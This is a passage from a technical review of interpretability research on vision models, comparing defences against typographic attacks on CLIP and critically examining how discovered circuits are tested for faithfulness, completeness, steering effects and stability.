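Digital text on ImageNet images is an artificial test. The Disentangling and PAINT datasets each contain fewer than 200 photographs of everyday objects with words on sticky notes. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* compares several defences on both datasets. One of them, Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix, learns an extra token for the text encoder and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The table gives average accuracy over five OpenCLIP models.

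| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Label-free, Clarity Score | 80.5% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Label-free, text attribution | 81.1% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

All the defences help on real photographs, so the selected heads respond to more than digital lettering. The ranking of the defences is less certain, because Hufe and colleagues obtained better results with more data, averaging 70.7% on Disentangling, and because PAINT has so few images that differences of a point or two mean little.

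Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues built a more varied test, *SCAM* (2025). Nine contributors photographed handwritten words in real scenes with their own phones, so the lighting, backgrounds and handwriting vary. The dataset includes each scene with the handwritten word, without it, and with the word added digitally, so testing a defence on it would show whether one that works on digital text also works on handwriting. *Dyslexify* and *Seeing Through Circuits* do not report results on SCAM, and the steering method has no published test on real photographs.

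The main cost of disabling text heads is that the model can no longer read well when it should. Hufe and colleagues measured this by asking the models to pick the word shown in an image from a short list:

| OpenCLIP model | Original | After Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% |

They recommend the altered models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading. Skin-lesion diagnosis may be such a case. Added text lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based model on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. Disabling the relevant heads brought accuracy to 81.4% with the added text and 84.4% without it.

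The label-free study does not measure the loss of reading ability. One version of its method disables a head only when the head's output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. When the Clarity Score selects the heads, this version reduces the average loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 percentage points, but it also lowers accuracy on Disentangling from 82.4% to 76.8%. Because it responds to the presence of writing, it would probably also disable heads when the model needs to read a street sign.

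Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, using a text detector to find writing and blurring it before the image reached the model. On their artificial attacks, this worked better than Dyslexify for all five models, with 79.6% against 68.8% for ViT-G, and it hardly affected clean accuracy. It requires running the detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation after the heads have been chosen. The circuit method is therefore valuable more for what it reveals about CLIP than for the protection it gives.

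Protecting the class token may not protect a larger system. Many models that answer questions about images pass the patch tokens to a language model, and those tokens can still contain the word. Liu and colleagues reported substantial gains from disabling text heads for all tokens in such systems. On the same benchmark, the later study found an improvement of only about one percentage point for Gemma 3 and no significant change for InternVL3.5. On the easy and medium questions, disabling random heads in the same layers of Gemma 3 worked about as well.

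## Tests of whether a discovered circuit explains the model

A circuit search returns a circuit even when the model has no compact mechanism for the behaviour. Researchers therefore test the circuit by running the model with only the circuit active, removing the circuit from the model, and comparing it with random parts of the model that are the same size. A circuit can pass any one of these tests without explaining the model.

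### Is the circuit enough, and does the model need it?

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is enough. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* expresses it as $f(C)$, the fraction of the class score that circuit $C$ recovers. Completeness is $f(G\setminus C)$, the fraction that remains after replacing the circuit's features with their median values and leaving the rest of the full model $G$ unchanged. A low value means that the model needs the circuit, so the paper reports one minus completeness.

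The paper's third measure, causality, tests the connections inside the circuit, which the other two do not. The paper ablates the circuit's features in one layer and averages the relative drop $\Delta d/d$ in the activation $d$ of each circuit feature in later layers.

These are the ranges across the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | One minus completeness | Causality |
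|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 27.0–30.2% | 78.1–90.1% | 31.1–35.6% |
| Selected features, full method | 82.3–94.1% | 99.6–99.8% | 53.8–54.8% |

Random circuits do well on completeness because removing enough features from the residual stream damages almost any prediction, so even a bad circuit can seem necessary. The simplest neuron circuits for the supervised ViT scored 95.2% on completeness but 23.0% on faithfulness, slightly below the 24.9% for random neurons.

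A good circuit can also fail the completeness test. If two routes carry the same evidence and the circuit contains only one of them, removing the circuit leaves the score unchanged.

The causality scores are lower, and random circuits score more than half as high. The average includes very large circuits, for which the ablation removes almost a whole layer. A circuit can also score well if the residual stream merely carries the same feature from layer to layer, because ablating the early copy weakens the later ones. The measure therefore detects dependence between features without distinguishing computation from copying.

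### One circuit, three scores

Papers differ in how they intervene on the model as well as in how they measure the class score:

| Study | Intervention | Reported number |
|---|---|---|
| Żukowska and colleagues | Edges outside the circuit carry signals from the painted-over image | Accuracy on images of the target class |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Features outside the circuit take their median values | Fraction of the target logit minus the mean logit, averaged over circuit sizes |
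| Ding and colleagues | Features inside the circuit receive random noise | Rise in the negative log-likelihood of the right concept |

A small example with two classes shows how far these numbers can diverge. Suppose the logits for "zebra" and "horse" are 6 and 2 in the full model, 1 and 2 with an empty circuit, and 3 and 2 with the circuit under test. The circuit still ranks "zebra" first, so its accuracy on this image is 100%. The zebra logit minus the mean logit is 2 in the full model, −0.5 with the empty circuit and 0.5 with the circuit, so the circuit recovers

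$$\frac{0.5-(-0.5)}{2-(-0.5)} = 40\%.$$

For one circuit on one image, the probability of "zebra" falls from 0.98 to 0.73, which raises the negative log-likelihood by 0.30.

Ding and colleagues damage the circuit, so a large effect supports it, whereas the other two studies keep only the circuit and measure how much of the model's behavior remains. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also caps each faithfulness value at 1, so a circuit that gives "zebra" a far higher score than the full model does still counts as perfectly faithful.

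The rule for which edges to keep can affect a circuit's score as much as the scoring formula. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested language-model circuits under two rules. The stricter rule kept only the selected edges. The looser rule, which is common in the literature, kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the looser rule.

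### Circuits that favour their own class

Żukowska and colleagues score a zebra circuit only on zebra photographs, so one that always answered "zebra" would get full marks.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use the same kind of score, and their results show that it can be a poor measure of recognition. They build circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and set everything outside the circuit to zero. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the full model is right 7% of the time and the circuits 94%. But the full model has to find the right class among 1,000, whereas the researchers use the right class to choose the circuit, applying the crocodile circuit only to crocodile photographs.

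The results for ImageNet-O are even harder to interpret as recognition. The paper says the dataset's images show objects from outside the model's 1,000 classes, so no class is correct. Yet the reported accuracy rises from 81% for the full model to 98% for the circuits. The paper does not define a correct answer here, but it is presumably the class under which the dataset files each image. If so, the circuits predict their class more often than the full model does on images that contain no object of that class.

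Vi-CD is less prone to this problem. If an image contains no object to paint over, the original and painted-over runs are identical, and the circuit gives exactly the same answer as the full model. A Vi-CD circuit therefore can't add a constant amount to the "zebra" score. Setting the other units to zero doesn't prevent this, because the remaining units keep their constant output. A Vi-CD circuit could still raise the "zebra" score in response to any large animal, especially since the search drops edges that lower the target's score.

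### Joining two class circuits

Two further experiments by Żukowska and colleagues are relevant to the one-class problem. They mine 20 circuits in OpenCLIP for each of the ten Imagenette classes and keep those with at least 80% accuracy. For every pair of classes, they form eight unions, each joining a circuit for one class with a circuit for the other, and test them on images of both classes. They report that the unions can distinguish the two classes without further training, and compare the unions with random sets of edges of similar size.

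A union that classified every image as a church would fail on every golf ball, so this test rules out a constant output from the union. The church circuit alone might still classify golf balls as churches, with the edges of the golf-ball circuit correcting the error in the union. The pairs are also easy, because Imagenette consists of easily distinguished classes, such as churches, golf balls, parachutes and garbage trucks. It has only one dog breed, so no pair tests whether a circuit for one corgi breed can exclude another corgi breed. And since the test images show only the two classes in the union, the union might still classify a photograph of a third class as one of those two.

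The other experiment finds a circuit for each pair of classes directly, using equal numbers of images from both. The circuit has to preserve the answers for both classes, so it can't pass by favouring one. Żukowska and colleagues found that, for every pair, most of the circuit's edges also appear in the single-class circuits of both classes. They conclude that telling two classes apart reuses the pathways for recognising each one.

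This overlap between classes is easy to obtain because an edge counts as part of a class's circuit if it appears in any of the repeated runs for that class. With 20 independent runs per class, an edge with a 10% chance of appearing in each run has an 88% chance of being counted for one class and a 77% chance of being counted for both of two classes. Counting only edges that appear in most runs would be stricter.

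Even a large overlap wouldn't solve the one-class problem. If the model uses the same edges for churches and golf balls, the classes must differ mostly in what those edges carry, which a list of edges doesn't show. The pair circuits are good evidence that compact circuits can discriminate between two classes, but they don't validate the single-class circuits.

One could test the zebra circuit directly by running it on photographs of horses, cows and golf balls and comparing how often it wrongly outputs "zebra" with how often the full model does. This requires no new circuit search.

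### Weapon circuits and random edges

Steering tests a circuit by using it to change the model's behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues used their three weapon circuits to suppress weapon-related directions in OpenCLIP's image encoder, then repeated the procedure with the same number of random edges. The table gives the results for each circuit on RoCOCO, the benchmark that adds danger-related words to captions, at a steering strength of 0.4 and averaged over three seeds:

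| Circuit | Danger captions retrieved, circuit edges | Danger captions retrieved, random edges | Right caption first, circuit edges | Right caption first, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.68% | 11.68% | 40.42% | 40.42% |
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% | 42.36% | 41.69% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% | 42.01% | 41.49% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% | 43.47% | 41.95% |

Random edges produce about 40% of the reduction in danger captions. The remaining gap of 3.5 to 3.9 points is at least twice the random edges' standard deviation across seeds, so the choice of edges seems to matter.

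However, if the procedure is otherwise the same, the control also computes a weapon direction for the randomly chosen components, some of which probably carry information about weapons. The comparison therefore tests the choice of edges but not the choice of direction. Steering the weapon circuit along an unrelated direction, such as one for golf balls, would test the direction. Steering with a golf-ball circuit would show whether a circuit for an unrelated object has a similar effect.

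The steering formula changes the output of the component at the start of an edge. If every later component receives the changed output, the experiment supports the choice of components more than the choice of connections between them.

### Restoring the rest of the network

Ding and colleagues had already shown that adding noise to the transcoder features in their circuits disrupts CLIP's predictions. In a recovery experiment, they keep the circuit intact and add strong noise to all the other features. They then restore those features step by step, starting with the most active, and record how much of the target logit returns. As a control, they protect a random set with the same number of features in each layer instead of the circuit.

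The circuit isn't enough on its own. With no outside features restored, it does no better than the random set, and both stay close to the baseline in which every feature is ablated. As outside features are restored, the circuit's recovery rises abruptly, from 0.50 of the original logit at 3% of those features to 0.98 at 4%, while the control conditions are still between 0.22 and 0.24. Ding and colleagues conclude that the circuit is a necessary backbone that needs only a small complement.

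That complement is small as a percentage but large in number. The transcoders have 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, or about 590,000, and the average circuit has 162. If the percentage refers to all features outside the circuit, 4% is about 23,600 features, roughly 145 times the size of the circuit. Only about 5% of features are active for any one image, so restoring the most active 4% would bring back around four fifths of them, and it isn't surprising that the model then works again.

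The control, which uses a random set of features in place of the circuit, is more informative. The prediction never recovers, even when all the features outside the circuit have been restored and only the circuit's own features are still disturbed. This is good evidence that the prediction depends on the circuit's features, although strong noise adds misleading signals as well as removing useful ones. Replacing the circuit's features with their averages would be a gentler test of the same claim.

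### Twenty circuits for one class

A circuit can pass all these tests even if much of its structure depends on the images used to find it. Żukowska and colleagues found 20 circuits for each class, each from a different sample of 128 images. The Jaccard similarity between circuits for the same class was 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size share 75% to 89% of their edges.

The overlap rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 images. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both the supervised ViT and OpenCLIP, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the runs. This may be because each layer has 12 heads and only one MLP block, so a single head often contributes little. Its effect may be close to the pruning threshold, where a small change in the sample determines whether pruning removes the edge.

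The paper also states that 34.5% of "all edges" appear in at least 90% of the runs for a class. If this figure describes the supervised ViT's sparse circuits, "all edges" probably doesn't mean all 2,041 edges in Vi-CD's graph. In that case, 704 edges would each appear in at least 90% of runs, and the average circuit would have at least 634 edges, or 31% of the graph. The sparse circuits keep fewer than 10% of the edges, which is at most 204.

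So "all edges" most likely means the edges that appear in at least one run for a class, pooled over the ten classes. Żukowska and colleagues don't state this, and the phrase could mean every edge in the full graph if the circuits in this experiment were at least three times larger than the sparse ones. On the more likely reading, about a third of the edges ever found for a class form a stable core, and the rest appear in only some runs. If the rest appeared in half of the runs on average, the core would make up about half of a typical circuit.

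### Redundant routes or a noisy search

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. In their view, the model has several partly overlapping routes to the same answer, and each search finds one of them. Alternatively, the search may select unreliably among edges that hardly matter. Using more images makes the circuits more alike without changing the model, which suggests that noise causes some of the variation. This result doesn't show how much variation would remain with unlimited images.

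Anani and colleagues treat unstable parts as a defect and remove them. Their method starts with 50 images of a class and runs a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets, deleting each image with probability $p = 0.6$. It includes a component if the search selects it with probability above $\tau = 0.95$, excludes it if that probability is below 0.05, and otherwise abstains, which also leaves the component out. A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that no included or excluded component would change status after

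$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{\log 0.55}{\log 0.6} \right\rfloor = 1$$

edit to the set of images. An edit means adding, removing or replacing one image.

This guarantee covers only a limited number of edits to the set of images. With 1,000 images per class, the ResNet-101 circuits that Anani and colleagues found could tolerate up to 59 edits and still score higher than uncertified ones. Żukowska and colleagues drew a new sample for each of their 20 circuits, which amounts to many edits. Anani and colleagues also repeated their procedure with 40 random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.973, but the seeds changed only the random deletions, not the original images.

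Stability also doesn't guarantee relevance. If a search always selected units that respond to the water behind a bird, the resulting circuit would be certified even though it relied on a shortcut. For the class "digital watch", however, the method dropped units that respond to hands and wrists and kept units that respond to watch faces. The average gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because they come from the one-class score. In ViT-B/16, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

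The vision experiments certify individual units, not edges. If the method were extended to Vi-CD and two edges carried the same evidence, the search might keep each of them half the time. Certification would then abstain on both, and the circuit would lose that evidence. The extension would also be slow. Anani and colleagues can reuse stored scores for each image, so 1,000 subsets take only 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. Vi-CD would have to repeat the whole search for every subset, because whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

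*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a way to reconcile redundancy and noise. The study used the ACDC algorithm to extract 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. It grouped the words by frequency and ran each extraction three times, with new data each time. Circuits for the same frequency group had average overlaps of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model. The edges that appeared for only one group were mostly attention edges, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three extractions.

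Despite these differences, the circuits were largely interchangeable. When the edges found for only one kind of word were added to a common core, they helped with the other kinds 81% to 97% as much as with their own kind. The study concludes that the search samples from a set of equivalent circuits. Redundant routes make several edges usable, and small differences in the data determine which ones end up in the circuit. To check that the tests could detect real differences, the same analysis was applied to small transformers trained for the study, which used different components for two known rules, and it distinguished the rules.

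Vision transformers may behave the same way, but similar overlap figures don't establish that they do. One could test each of the 20 zebra circuits on the images used to find the others, then test the stable core alone. If the core works as well as the full circuits, the unstable edges are mostly noise. If the core fails while the full circuits remain interchangeable, the model probably has redundant routes. Repeating the search on the same 128 images with the edges in a different order would show how much of the variation comes from the search rather than the sample.
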